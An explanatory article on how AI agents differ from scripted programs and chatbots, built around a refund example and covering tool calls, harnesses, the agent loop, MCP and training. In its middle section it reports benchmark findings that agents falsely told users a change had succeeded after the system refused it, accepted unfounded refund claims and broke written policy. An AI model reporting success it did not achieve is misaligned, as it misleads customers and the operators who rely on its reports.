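# What distinguishes an AI agent from a chatbot

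## The same request handled by a scripted program, a chatbot and an agent

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to choose an action, has other software carry it out, and then chooses the next action based on the result. A chatbot may use the same model, but it only returns text for a person to read. Companies now sell agents that write software, operate a web browser or handle customer complaints. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that 24 of them came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

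Suppose a customer tells an online shop that order 4417, an $80 kettle, arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The courier delivered the parcel 34 days ago. The shop allows refunds for only 30 days after delivery, but exempts goods damaged in transit from that limit. So the customer should get a refund if the kettle broke in transit, and the records may contain evidence that it did.

### The scripted program

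Suppose first that the shop handles refunds with an ordinary program. The customer types the order number into a web form and picks "refund" from a menu. The program reads the delivery date from the order database, counts 34 days since delivery, compares that with the 30-day limit and sends a refusal. It will do the same for any other customer with the same dates.

The refusal is wrong because the programmer wrote no branch for transit damage. If couriers reported damage by ticking a box, the programmer could add a line of code that checks the box before the date. The script would then handle this case correctly, and more cheaply and predictably than the chatbot or the agent. A script is less suitable when the evidence is in a sentence that a driver typed on a phone, or when there are too many exceptions for anyone to maintain the code. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* compares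 a traditional rules engine to a checklist and recommends agents for work that doesn't suit a checklist, such as refund approval. The guide says a deterministic program (one that always gives the same output for the same input) may be enough for tasks without these difficulties.

### The chatbot

"Chatbot" here means a text-only system that passes a person's message to a language model and shows the person the text that comes back. Many products sold as chatbots can now do more. Staufer and colleagues classed 12 of their 30 agents as chat applications with agentic tools. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a chatbot as a user interface built around an agent, which is close to the opposite of the usage here.

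The large language model inside the chatbot ("model" from now on) is a neural network that its developers trained to predict the next piece of text. In *How coding agents work*, the software developer Simon Willison gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". These pieces of text, called tokens, are often words or parts of words. The software represents each token as a number, so Willison's phrase becomes a sequence of six integers. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusted, stay fixed during inference. The context, which is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output, differs from one customer to the next.

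For the broken kettle, the context holds the customer's message and the shop's refund policy, which an employee has pasted into the chatbot's instructions. With these, the model can give a better answer than the script's. Its reply explains that the 30-day limit does not apply to transit damage, suggests photographing the kettle, and includes a polite draft letter to the returns department. But the context doesn't show what the courier recorded, or even that order 4417 exists, and the chatbot can't find out. If the reply included "I have refunded your $80", that sentence would be false. The customer still has to send the letter, and someone at the shop has to open the order.

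### The agent

The agent may run on the same model as the chatbot, but the shop adds tools and a harness. A tool is an operation outside the model that the model can request, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that carries out these requests and returns the results. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a university textbook, describes an agentic model as a model plus a harness.

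The model in this arrangement still produces only text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness can act on this request.

Suppose the shop provides four tools, one each for looking up an order, reading the courier's record of a parcel, issuing a refund, and passing the case to an employee. The case might then go as follows.

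| Step | Output of the model | Action of the harness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Request to look up order 4417 | Queries the order database | Kettle, $80, delivered 34 days ago, parcel number |
| 2 | Request for the courier's record of that parcel | Queries the courier's system | Driver's note: carton crushed on one side, contents rattle |
| 3 | Request to refund $80 on order 4417 | Sends the refund to the payment system | Confirmation that the payment went through |
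| 4 | Message telling the customer about the refund | Delivers the message and stops | None |

Each step is a separate inference with a longer context than the last, because the harness adds every result before it calls the model again. By step 3 the context contains the driver's note, which neither the script nor the chatbot had. This cycle of model output, tool execution and returned result is called the agent loop. It continues until a stopping condition is met, in this case a reply without a tool call. OpenAI's guide also mentions errors and a maximum number of turns. A run is one complete attempt at the task, from the customer's message to the end of the loop.

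Four steps is a very short run for an agent. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's account of its coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single message. These could fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one inference.

The first two tool calls in the table only read information, while the third moves money. A change that a tool call makes outside the conversation is called a side effect. Law and colleagues contrast a tool that adds two numbers, which has no side effects, with one that writes a file and commits it to a shared code repository. In the shop, looking up the order twice by mistake would do no harm, but issuing the refund twice would cost $80.

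Nobody at the shop wrote an instruction to read the courier's record after the order. If the order database had shown a delivery 12 days ago, the model might have requested the refund straight away. If the courier's record had been blank, a sensible next output would have been a question to the customer or a request to pass the case to an employee. The shop may also want a person involved for reasons unrelated to the evidence. OpenAI's guide lists large refunds among the actions that call for human oversight until a team is confident in the agent's reliability. The shop decides what counts as large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a test of a support agent in which the refund must be $100 or less. With that limit, the kettle refund would go through without an employee.

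### How the agent could get it wrong

Suppose the same customer also bought an $80 toaster, order 4471, and the model's third output requests a refund for that order instead. The request is well formed and the amount is right. The harness sends it, the payment system confirms it, and the shop's books show a refund for a toaster that works.

Agents have made mistakes of this kind in tests. Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, had people read simulated airline and retail conversations in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, played the service agent. In some conversations, the agent picked the wrong item, applied a request to the wrong order, or dealt with only some of the items the customer had named. It also sometimes confused a return with an exchange and so called the wrong tool.

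Mix-ups between customers look rarer in models newer than GPT-4o. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026) ran 19 current models three times each on 41 tasks in simulated business systems, where software recorded every attempted change and stopped it from taking effect. One task involved two customer accounts that look alike. Graders found the class of violation that includes writing to the wrong account in only 13 of 2,304 answered runs, and nearly all 13 came from an unrelated task about deleting records.

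False claims were far more common. They were the main violation in 290 runs, typically a claim that a change had gone through when the system had just refused it. In the kettle case, the agent would tell the customer that $80 was on its way after the payment system had rejected the refund. To guard against this, Anthropic's guide to evaluation separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the test is whether the reservation exists in the database.

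The agent can also take a customer's word for something that only the shop can decide. In one task set by Sadon and colleagues, a customer had written on a support ticket that a staff member had already agreed to a full refund and a discount, though nobody had. On the six tasks about refunds and orders, GPT-6 Astra committed no violation in 18 runs, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 committed one in 12 of 18. The two models did about equally well on the benchmark as a whole. The researchers designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the figures are a poor guide to how often an ordinary refund goes wrong. But they suggest that replacing one good model with another can change how a refund agent behaves, even if the shop changes nothing else.

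A chatbot can make many of the same mistakes in what it writes, but Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when people act on their output, while agents can cause it directly. The customer has a chance to notice a wrong order number in a chatbot's draft letter, but the agent sends the refund on the toaster before anyone has reviewed it.

### A working definition

This case suggests a working definition of an agent as a system in which a model chooses actions at inference time, other software carries them out, and the model uses the results to choose its next action.

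The scripted program fails the first clause of this test because a programmer chose its actions before the customer wrote. The chatbot fails the second because no software carries out any action. An intermediate system fails only the last clause. Its model reads the customer's message and outputs one refund request, the harness executes the request, and the process ends. This system acts on the world, but a refusal from the payment system would never reach the model, so it could not affect what the model does next.

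Engineers have settled on a similar definition. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) concluded that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", after avoiding the word for years and collecting 211 definitions from people on Twitter. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just models using tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment.

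"Chooses" is shorthand here, and means that the model's output determined which of several possible actions the shop's agent took next. Staufer and colleagues also use the word for a computational process, and they caution that it does not imply intention or consciousness.

### Three times at which a decision can be fixed

Every system in the example contains decisions, and what separates the systems is largely when those decisions became fixed.

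A programmer fixes some of these decisions in code, such as the comparison of 34 with 30. The shop's programmers also decided which four tools the agent has and how many steps a run may take, and no customer's message can change either.

Others become fixed when a developer trains the model. Training affects, for instance, how likely the model is to look something up before it answers. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of Toolformer, which its developers trained, starting from a few demonstrations, to label for itself where calling an outside program would help. Every shop that uses a model gets the tendencies it acquired in training. The kettle seller can steer them with instructions but did not choose them.

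The agent's model makes the remaining decisions during inference, with this customer's details in the context. It decides whether to read the courier's record and whether a crushed carton counts as damage in transit. In some models, the point at which the model decides whether to call a tool is easy to locate. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) looks at Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the first token of the output shows whether the model is calling a tool or answering in words.

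Van Duijn and colleagues write that researchers long concentrated on what a model learns in training, but that what it learns at inference time now plays a growing part. In the shop, this second kind of learning happens when the driver's note enters the context. The note changes the next output but not the model's parameters, so a run for another customer tomorrow starts without it.

In the script, the 30-day rule is code, and a request on day 34 cannot get past it. In the agent, the same rule is a sentence in the context, which the model has to apply afresh in every run. This lets the agent honour the exemption for transit damage, but it also means the agent can break the rule. In one run that Mishra and colleagues examined, the written policy allowed exchanges only for orders with the status "delivered", but the agent tried to exchange an office chair and a pet bed from an order that no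 longer had that status. A shop that wants to guarantee a limit, such as no refund over $100 without an employee's approval, therefore has to put it in the harness, where code enforces it as in the script.

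## How a model's text becomes an action

The model executes nothing itself, so every refund passes through the harness, and the shop can set a refund limit there. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the developer specifies the available operations and the form of their inputs, and the model determines when to request them. In the kettle case, the harness made the $80 refund by reading the model's third output and contacting the payment system.

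### One round trip for the refund

Before the model can request a refund, the harness has to send it a description of the refund tool. An invented example, in a common text format for structured data called JSON, might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refunds an order to the original payment card. Look up the order first.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
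    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Order number, such as 4417" },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number", "description": "Amount in US dollars" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_usd"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The first two entries give the tool's name and its purpose in ordinary English. The rest is a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. This one requires an order number as text and an amount as a number, and allows no other arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling* suggests checking whether an intern could use the tool correctly with only this information. If the intern would have questions, the developer should add the answers.

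The harness sends this description along with those of the other three tools, the shop's instructions and the customer's message. Tool descriptions take up space in the context, and OpenAI bills for them as input tokens. OpenAI loosely suggests offering fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn. With a larger collection, newer models can search for a tool and load its description only when they need it. The code behind the tool never enters the context, so if the shop connected `issue_refund` to a test copy of its payment system, the model would receive the same description.

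By the third step of the run, the context also contains the order record and the driver's note about the crushed carton. The model provider's server then returns this response:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "tool_call",
  "output": [
    {
      "type": "tool_call",
      "id": "call_3",
      "name": "issue_refund",
      "arguments": { "order_id": "4417", "amount_usd": 80 }
    }
  ]
}
```

The harness finds the function in its own code that matches the name `issue_refund` and runs it with the two arguments. That function contacts the payment system. The harness then puts the payment system's answer into a result:

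```json
{
  "type": "tool_result",
  "call_id": "call_3",
  "is_error": false,
  "content": "Refund accepted: $80.00 for order 4417."
}
```

The identifier `call_3` links the result to the request. The harness adds both to the context and calls the model again, and this time the response contains no tool call:

```json
{
  "stop_reason": "end_turn",
  "output": [
    { "type": "text", "text": "I've refunded $80 for your broken kettle." }
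  ]
}
```

The result is the model's only evidence that the refund happened. If a bug in the harness returned "Refund accepted" before the payment system responded, the model would probably write the customer the same message, which might be false.

### The agent loop and its exits

The harness repeats this round trip until it reaches an exit. As an algorithm, the agent loop is short:

```text
context = instructions + tool descriptions + customer's message
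repeat at most 20 times:
    response = call the model with context
    add response to context
    if response.stop_reason is not "tool_call":
        return response
    for each tool call in response:
        result = run the tool, or describe the error
        add result to context
pass the case to an employee
```

Each response has a stop reason, a label that shows why the model stopped generating text. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven stop reasons. A simple harness continues its loop if the label indicates a tool call and ends the loop for any other label. The program around the loop then has to handle the stop reason that ended it.

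| Exit | What happened | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The model finished its response without a tool call | Show the reply to the customer |
| Return to the user | The model finished its response with a question | Show the question, then restart the loop with the customer's answer |
| Token limit | The response reached its maximum length or filled the context window | Treat the response as incomplete |
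| Refusal | The model or a safety filter declined the request | Try another model or pass the case to an employee |
| Step limit | The harness reached its own maximum number of rounds | Pass the case to an employee |
| Error | The request to the provider failed, so no response exists | Wait and try again |

A final answer and a question to the customer have the same stop reason, because in both cases the model finished writing. The stop reason therefore can't show whether the task is complete. A false message about a refund that the payment system had rejected would also have the same stop reason.

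Some runs end early because of how the harness formats its messages. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes returns an empty response after a tool result. One cause is a harness that adds a line, such as "Here's the result", after every result. The model treats the added line as a user's message and follows the pattern by ending its turn after a tool call.

A token limit can also cut off a tool call partway through. The refund request might end at `"amount_usd": 8`, and a harness that repaired it by adding the missing brackets would refund $8 instead of $80. Anthropic advises sending the whole request again with a higher limit.

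Refusals are also easy to miss, because they arrive as successful responses and a harness that checks only for failed requests won't detect them.

The loop can continue after a tool fails. If the payment system is offline, the harness can return a result with `is_error` set to true and a short explanation for the model to respond to. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude typically corrects and repeats an invalid call two or three times before it apologises to the user. Because calls can be repeated, a refund tool needs protection against paying the same refund twice.

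### How the harness recognises a call

In the first generation of tool use, the harness had to find each call in the model's ordinary text. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents a method that the company was already advising developers to abandon in 2024, when its Claude 3 models were current. The developer described the tools in the instructions and showed the model how to write a call between an opening and a closing tag, like those on a web page. The developer also registered the closing tag as a stop sequence, a string of characters that makes the provider's server stop generating as soon as the model writes it.

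The harness then searched the text for the tags, extracted the tool's name and arguments, ran the tool, and pasted the result back between another pair of tags. In one example, the user asks for the share price of General Motors. The model first writes a call to find the company's ticker symbol and stops. After the harness pastes in the symbol, the model writes a call for the price.

The stop sequence mattered because the model would otherwise have kept writing after a complete call, and a likely continuation is the call's result. It could have invented a share price and carried on as if a tool had returned it.

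This method depended on exact spelling, because a harness that looked for a particular closing tag would miss a call with that tag misspelled and might show the half-finished request to the customer. Anthropic also recommended offering no more than three to five tools at a time.

Today the provider's software does this work and returns text and tool calls as separate blocks with labelled fields, as in the refund example, so the harness only has to read the label. The actual label depends on the provider. Anthropic marks a call as `tool_use` and OpenAI marks it as `function_call`. The model still writes a sequence of tokens, and OpenAI says it inserts the tool descriptions into the model's instructions in a syntax the model learned in training. So tagged text has not entirely disappeared, but the provider now chooses the format, trains the model on it and extracts the calls.

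Anthropic's rule of thumb for developers is that if they are writing code to search a model's prose for a decision, that decision should have been a tool call. If the shop's harness scanned replies for the word "refund", it could issue a refund when the model wrote "I can't refund this order".

### Schema checking and constrained output

A labelled block can still contain bad arguments. The model might write the amount as "eighty dollars" or leave out the order number. The harness can check the arguments against the schema after the model has written them and return an error if they don't fit.

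Providers can also prevent such mistakes while the model is writing. A model produces a call one token at a time. Under constrained output, the provider's software turns the schema into a grammar and, at each step, excludes every token that would break it. After `"amount_usd":`, for instance, the software allows tokens that can begin a number but excludes a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text.

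According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, the strict setting guarantees that Claude's arguments match the tool's schema and that the tool it names exists. In the document's example, a booking system needs the number of passengers as a whole number. Without the setting, Claude might write "two", or the digit 2 in quotation marks, and the booking code would fail.

Neither guarantee ensures that the call is correct. The mistaken refund for the toaster satisfies the schema because 4471 and 4417 are both text.

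*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much constraining a model's output to a schema improves the content of its calls. It tested four model families on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares each call with the expected function and arguments without running anything. The Llama and Mistral models produced valid calls every time without a schema constraint, and adding one changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points.

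Constraints help a model that often gets the form wrong. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) tested a model that refines a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing it from left to right. Without constraints, the model sometimes wrote prose where the benchmark expected a call, misspelt an argument or named a function that didn't exist. Constraints removed these failures. The calls that were still wrong had a valid form, but the model had picked the wrong value from several that the schema allowed.

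Even a test of content can miss this kind of error. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) scores form and content separately, which is better than checking form alone. But its content score for a tool call gives half the marks for choosing the right function and half for including the required arguments, so a refund for the toaster would get full marks.

The shop can do more to prevent this by giving the model fewer arguments to fill in. OpenAI advises developers not to ask the model for an argument their program already has. If the customer opened the chat from the page for order 4417, the shop can remove `order_id` from the schema and have the harness supply the number, which makes a refund for the toaster impossible. This doesn't work if the customer has two recent orders and has only written "my kettle is broken". Listing the permitted order numbers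 in the schema would then exclude other customers' orders, but not the order for the toaster.

### Who runs the tool

All four of the shop's tools run in the shop's own program. According to Anthropic, most tool use works this way, with developers writing the schema, running the code and returning the results.

For a few common operations, such as editing files or running commands, Anthropic publishes the schema, but the developer's program still carries out the operation. Anthropic trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with these exact schemas, and reports that Claude therefore calls these tools more reliably than equivalent tools that a developer defines.

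Other tools run on the provider's servers. If the shop lets its agent search the web for product recalls, Anthropic's servers can run the search, add the results to the context and call the model again before the shop's program receives a response. The provider then in effect runs part of the harness, and the shop can see the searches only after they have run.

The server's loop has its own limit, ten rounds by default. When the loop reaches that limit, the server returns a response with a stop reason that marks the turn as paused, and the developer's program has to send the conversation back so that the model can continue. A harness that followed the pseudocode above would wrongly end the run at this pause.

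### Several calls in one response

One response can contain several tool calls. If the customer asks about two orders, the model can request both lookups at once, and the harness can run them in parallel. The harness returns each result with the identifier of its call, so the results can arrive in any order.

Parallel calls suit operations that don't depend on each other. In the kettle case, the model can't request the courier's record alongside the order lookup, because the lookup provides the parcel number. It could request the lookup and the refund together, since the customer's message contains the order number, but it would then write the refund request before seeing the lookup's result. Developers can prevent this by turning parallel calls off. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* shows the setting in its basic example of a round trip, and OpenAI has an equivalent.

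A newer variant lets the model write a small program that makes the calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes JavaScript programs with loops and conditions. OpenAI runs these programs in an isolated environment, while the developer's application still runs its own tools. A program could look up 200 orders and return only those with damage reports, which would keep the other records out of the model's context. The model still determines what the program does, but it does so in advance, so the program follows fixed rules between lookups, much like the scripted refund program.

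### Controlling a browser or desktop

Some systems have no dedicated tool, only a screen designed for people. An agent can still use them if the harness offers tools for taking a screenshot, moving the mouse, clicking, typing and opening a web page. The round trip stays the same. The model requests a screenshot, the harness returns an image, the model requests a click at a position on the screen, and the harness performs the click.

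To refund the kettle this way, the agent might open the shop's order page, type 4417 into the search box, click "Refund" and confirm. This could take a dozen round trips where `issue_refund` takes one. Working through the page also weakens the protection a schema offers. The harness can reject a call to `issue_refund` for more than $100 because the call contains the amount. A click contains only a position, and the same click could confirm a refund of $80 or $800. To enforce the limit, the shop would have to put it in the order system or have the harness read the page before each click.

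Constrained output is also less widely available for these tools. Anthropic rejects requests that apply its strict setting to its browser and desktop toolsets.

### The Model Context Protocol

The shop's second tool reads a courier company's records. Without a common standard, every shop that wanted this tool would have to write its own code to connect to the courier, and the courier might have to support several kinds of agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, provides a shared format for such connections.

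The courier publishes an MCP server, a program that offers one or more tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes the agent application as a host that runs one or more clients, which exchange messages with servers. The shop's client first asks the courier's server for a list of its tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, the same parts as the description of `issue_refund`. The harness passes these entries to the model. When the model writes a call, the client forwards the name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. The harness translates between the model's text and the protocol's messages, so the model doesn't need any information about the protocol.

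As of early December 2026, the current version of MCP is 2026-07-28, named after its release date. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) counts it as the fifth release of the specification and reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building MCP connections, four times as many as at the start of the year. Delimarsky and Soria Parra's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) sets 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version and plans two releases a year, in March and September.

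The main change in the July version was to make the protocol stateless. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) explains that a client and server no longer open a session before they exchange requests. Each request carries all the information needed to process it, so any copy of a busy server can answer. A tool that has to keep information between calls can return an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, which the model includes in its next call. The designers found this worked better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier. However, the model must copy the identifier correctly.

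The same version lets a tool respond to a call with a request for input instead of a result, for example when the refund server needs a confirmation. The client collects the answer from the user and sends the original call again with the answer attached. This is another way for a run to return to the user, at the tool's request rather than the model's.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises the connection between client and server but doesn't make either side trustworthy. A server can attach notes about how its tools behave, for example that a tool only reads data. The MCP specification requires clients to treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server. It also requires servers to validate every input, even though a client may already have constrained the model's output. Correctly formatted input can still contain a date in the past or an order number that belongs to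 someone else.

### Tools that read, compute and change things

The shop's two lookups only read information. Like the refund, passing the case to an employee has a side effect because it adds an item to that person's queue. Other tools, such as one that counts the days since delivery, only compute.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) is the largest study of how common these types are. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected MCP servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and from Smithery, a directory of such servers. A language model checked that each entry was a real server with clearly defined tools, which reduced 73,338 candidates to 19,388 servers. These offered 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026.

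Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools into perception, reasoning and action, or roughly reading, computing and changing things. To check the labels, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Stein also matched about a quarter of the tools to download records from two public software libraries, as a rough measure of use.

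| Type of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Perception (reads) | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning (computes) | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action (changes) | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Half of the published tools are read-only, but action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. Stein attributes the shift mainly to general-purpose tools that control a browser or a whole computer.

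These percentages are based on downloads, so they don't show how often agents change things. An installed tool might run thousands of times or never. The records also count servers, not individual tools, so Stein assumed that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. A developer who installs a browser server only to read web pages therefore adds to the action count if the server can also click. The categories are also imprecise. A calculator counts as reasoning, but a tool that runs code counts as action even if the code only adds two numbers.

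The sample also leans towards programmers. Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Private tools, such as a shop's own refund function, don't appear. Stein cautions that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The data is better evidence of developers' growing demand for agents that can act than of what agents do in ordinary businesses.

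Most action tools in the study support medium-stakes work, such as editing files. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools for high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern. The number of public MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

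## How the model chooses its next step

An agent's actions depend on which output the model produces at each step. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe this choice as a probability distribution over possible actions, given the context. With small changes to their notation, one step looks like this:

```text
a_t ~ P(a | c_t)
c_(t+1) = c_t + a_t + o_t
```

`t` numbers the steps of a run. The context at step t is `c_t`, and the model's output is `a_t`, which is either a message or a tool call. `P(a | c_t)` is the probability the model assigns to each possible output `a` in that context, and the tilde means that the model's output is sampled from this distribution. The result of the call is `o_t`. The second line adds the output and its result to the context for the next step.

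In the kettle case, `c_1` contains the shop's instructions, the four tool descriptions and the customer's message. The first output, `a_1`, is the request to look up order 4417, and `o_1` is the order record. By step 3 the context also includes the driver's note about the crushed carton. A refund request could therefore be unlikely at step 1 and very likely at step 3, even though the model's parameters haven't changed.

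A text-only chatbot is the special case in which every action `a_t` is a message and every observation `o_t` is whatever the person types next. Its context still grows with each exchange.

### The choices within one output

A single output can settle several matters at once.

| Choice | In the kettle case | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to act | Look up the order or reply straight away | Quoting the 30-day rule without looking up the order |
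| Which tool to use | Courier's record or refund | Requesting the refund before reading the driver's note |
| What arguments to give | Order 4417, $80 | Order 4471, the toaster |
| Whether to ask the user | Ask which order, if the message doesn't identify one | Guessing the order number |
| Whether to stop | Confirm the refund and end the run | Promising a refund and ending without requesting it |

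The model writes a call one token at a time, so the probability of the whole call is the product of the probabilities of its parts, each given the parts before it. Suppose that at step 3 the model gives a probability of 0.90 to starting a tool call, then 0.95 to naming the refund tool, then 0.98 to filling in 4417 and 80. The probability of the correct request is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. The remaining 0.06 of the probability for tool calls covers wrong calls, such as a refund for the toaster. The 0.10 for outputs without a call includes asking the customer a question and ending the run. The provider's software picks one of these outputs, partly by chance, and the harness receives only that one.

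### How models learned to call tools

A model that has only learned to continue ordinary text is unlikely to produce a valid tool call. OpenAI faced this problem when it connected GPT-3, a text-only model, to a simplified web browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave the model a written summary of the current page and a short list of commands, such as searching, following a link, scrolling and quoting a passage. Any other text counted as an invalid action. To teach the model these commands, the researchers recorded about 6,000 examples of people answering questions with the same browser and trained it to imitate them. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer.

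The best WebGPT system generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one people were predicted to prefer most. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time. Unlike in the formula above, WebGPT's context didn't grow. Each step started fresh, with the summary as the only record of earlier steps.

ReAct produced similar behaviour without training the model on demonstrations. In the main experiments, Yao and colleagues wrote one to six sample runs by hand and put them in the context of PaLM-540B, a Google model. The samples mixed actions with "thoughts", sentences of reasoning that change nothing outside the model and return no result, but stay in the context for later steps.

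On questions that required facts from several Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right with thoughts and actions, 25.7% with actions alone, and 29.4% with reasoning alone and no access to Wikipedia. When checking factual claims, it got 60.9% right with thoughts and actions, 58.9% with actions alone, and 56.3% with reasoning alone. The gains were larger in a text-based game and a simulated online shop, where ReAct beat systems trained on many examples by 34 and 10 percentage points.

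*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for these gains. Based on experiments, it attributes the success in tasks like the text-based game to sample runs that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. Trivial changes to the samples, such as using synonyms, also affected performance.

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model generate its own training examples of tool calls. They showed GPT-J, a fairly small open model, a handful of sample calls and had it insert possible calls into ordinary text. They then ran the calls and kept only those that made the following text easier to predict. In one example they kept, the text says that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test, and a calculator result of 0.29 makes the "29%" that follows much easier to predict.

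The rule for keeping a call was:

```text
L_without - L_with >= threshold
```

Here `L` measures how badly the model predicts the next few tokens. `L_with` is the value when the model has the call and its result. `L_without` is the lower of the values with no call and with a call but no result. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 2.0 cut the number of calculator examples from 3,680 to 138.

After training on the tool calls that survived filtering, Toolformer outperformed the original GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger, at completing factual statements. It called the question-answering tool in 98.1% of these cases. But the researchers had made calls more likely by starting one whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most likely next tokens. They also allowed only one call per input, so Toolformer never had to choose a second action based on the result of the first.

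Reinforcement learning can train the model on longer sequences of actions. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the agentic version as training through repeated interaction with software that can execute the model's calls. The model attempts a task, receives results, and earns a reward for the outcome or for individual steps. Training then makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Use Agentic Tasks* (2026) explains that labelling every intermediate action is expensive, so researchers often have a program check the whole run and give one reward at the end.

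A common method called GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries the kettle case eight times and five runs end with the right refund. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average reward is 0.625. Training makes the outputs of the five successful runs more likely because they scored above the average, and makes the outputs of the other three less likely. Nobody has to specify that the model should check the courier's record before issuing the refund. But if a successful run looked up the order twice, training also reinforces the unnecessary lookup.

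Zeng, You and colleagues observed this side effect in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026). When they rewarded only correct final answers, the number of rounds with tool calls rose by as much as 65% during training. When they also rewarded efficiency, these rounds fell by 66.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and by 60.7% in one with 32 billion, with no loss of accuracy.

This kind of training needs many tasks and working tools. According to *Agent-World* (2026), research has moved from single tools such as search to long tasks on the web and training with simulated users. *ToolVerse* (2026) automates part of the work by converting tool definitions into working MCP environments. It also maps which tools depend on the output of others, as the courier lookup depends on the order lookup. SENTINEL examines the model's failed runs and generates new tasks that target the same mistakes.

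Cost also affects the choice of training tasks. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) uses a travel-planning test partly because many copies can run locally for free, while training on the open web requires paying for each outside service.

Training on a fixed tool format also helps when a call fails. Anthropic reports that Claude recovers from errors more gracefully with the schemas it was trained on than with a developer's own version of the same tool.

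### What shifts the choice during a run

The shop can influence the model's choices through the context and the provider's settings. The strongest control is a setting that rules out some outputs. Anthropic's *Define tools* lists four options, and OpenAI offers equivalents.

| Anthropic's setting | OpenAI's setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `auto` | `auto` | The model may write a message or call tools |
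| `any` | `required` | The model must call a tool but can pick which one |
| `tool`, with a name | A named function | The model must call that tool |
| `none` | `none` | The model can only write a message |

OpenAI also lets developers restrict the model to some of its tools at any step. The shop could use this to withhold the refund tool until the model has looked up the order.

A forced call may not suit the customer's request. If the shop forced the refund tool at the first step, the model would request a refund even for a customer who only wanted to know when a parcel would arrive. In Claude models that allow forced calls, forcing also bypasses reasoning, because Anthropic's software writes the start of the response so that a tool call has to follow. The latest edition of Anthropic's guide, the Chinese-language *定义工具*, lists six recent models that reject forced calls, including Claude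 Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Developers who use these models have to leave the setting on `auto` and rely on instructions.

Instructions control tool use less precisely. Anthropic's developer cookbook warns that Claude can call tools too readily, and gives an example instruction to search the web only for questions it can't confidently answer. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested similar wording on six open models. Telling them to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls, but in some models it also prevented calls they needed. For each call per task that this instruction saved, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones, while Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model from Meta, lost almost none even on hard tasks.

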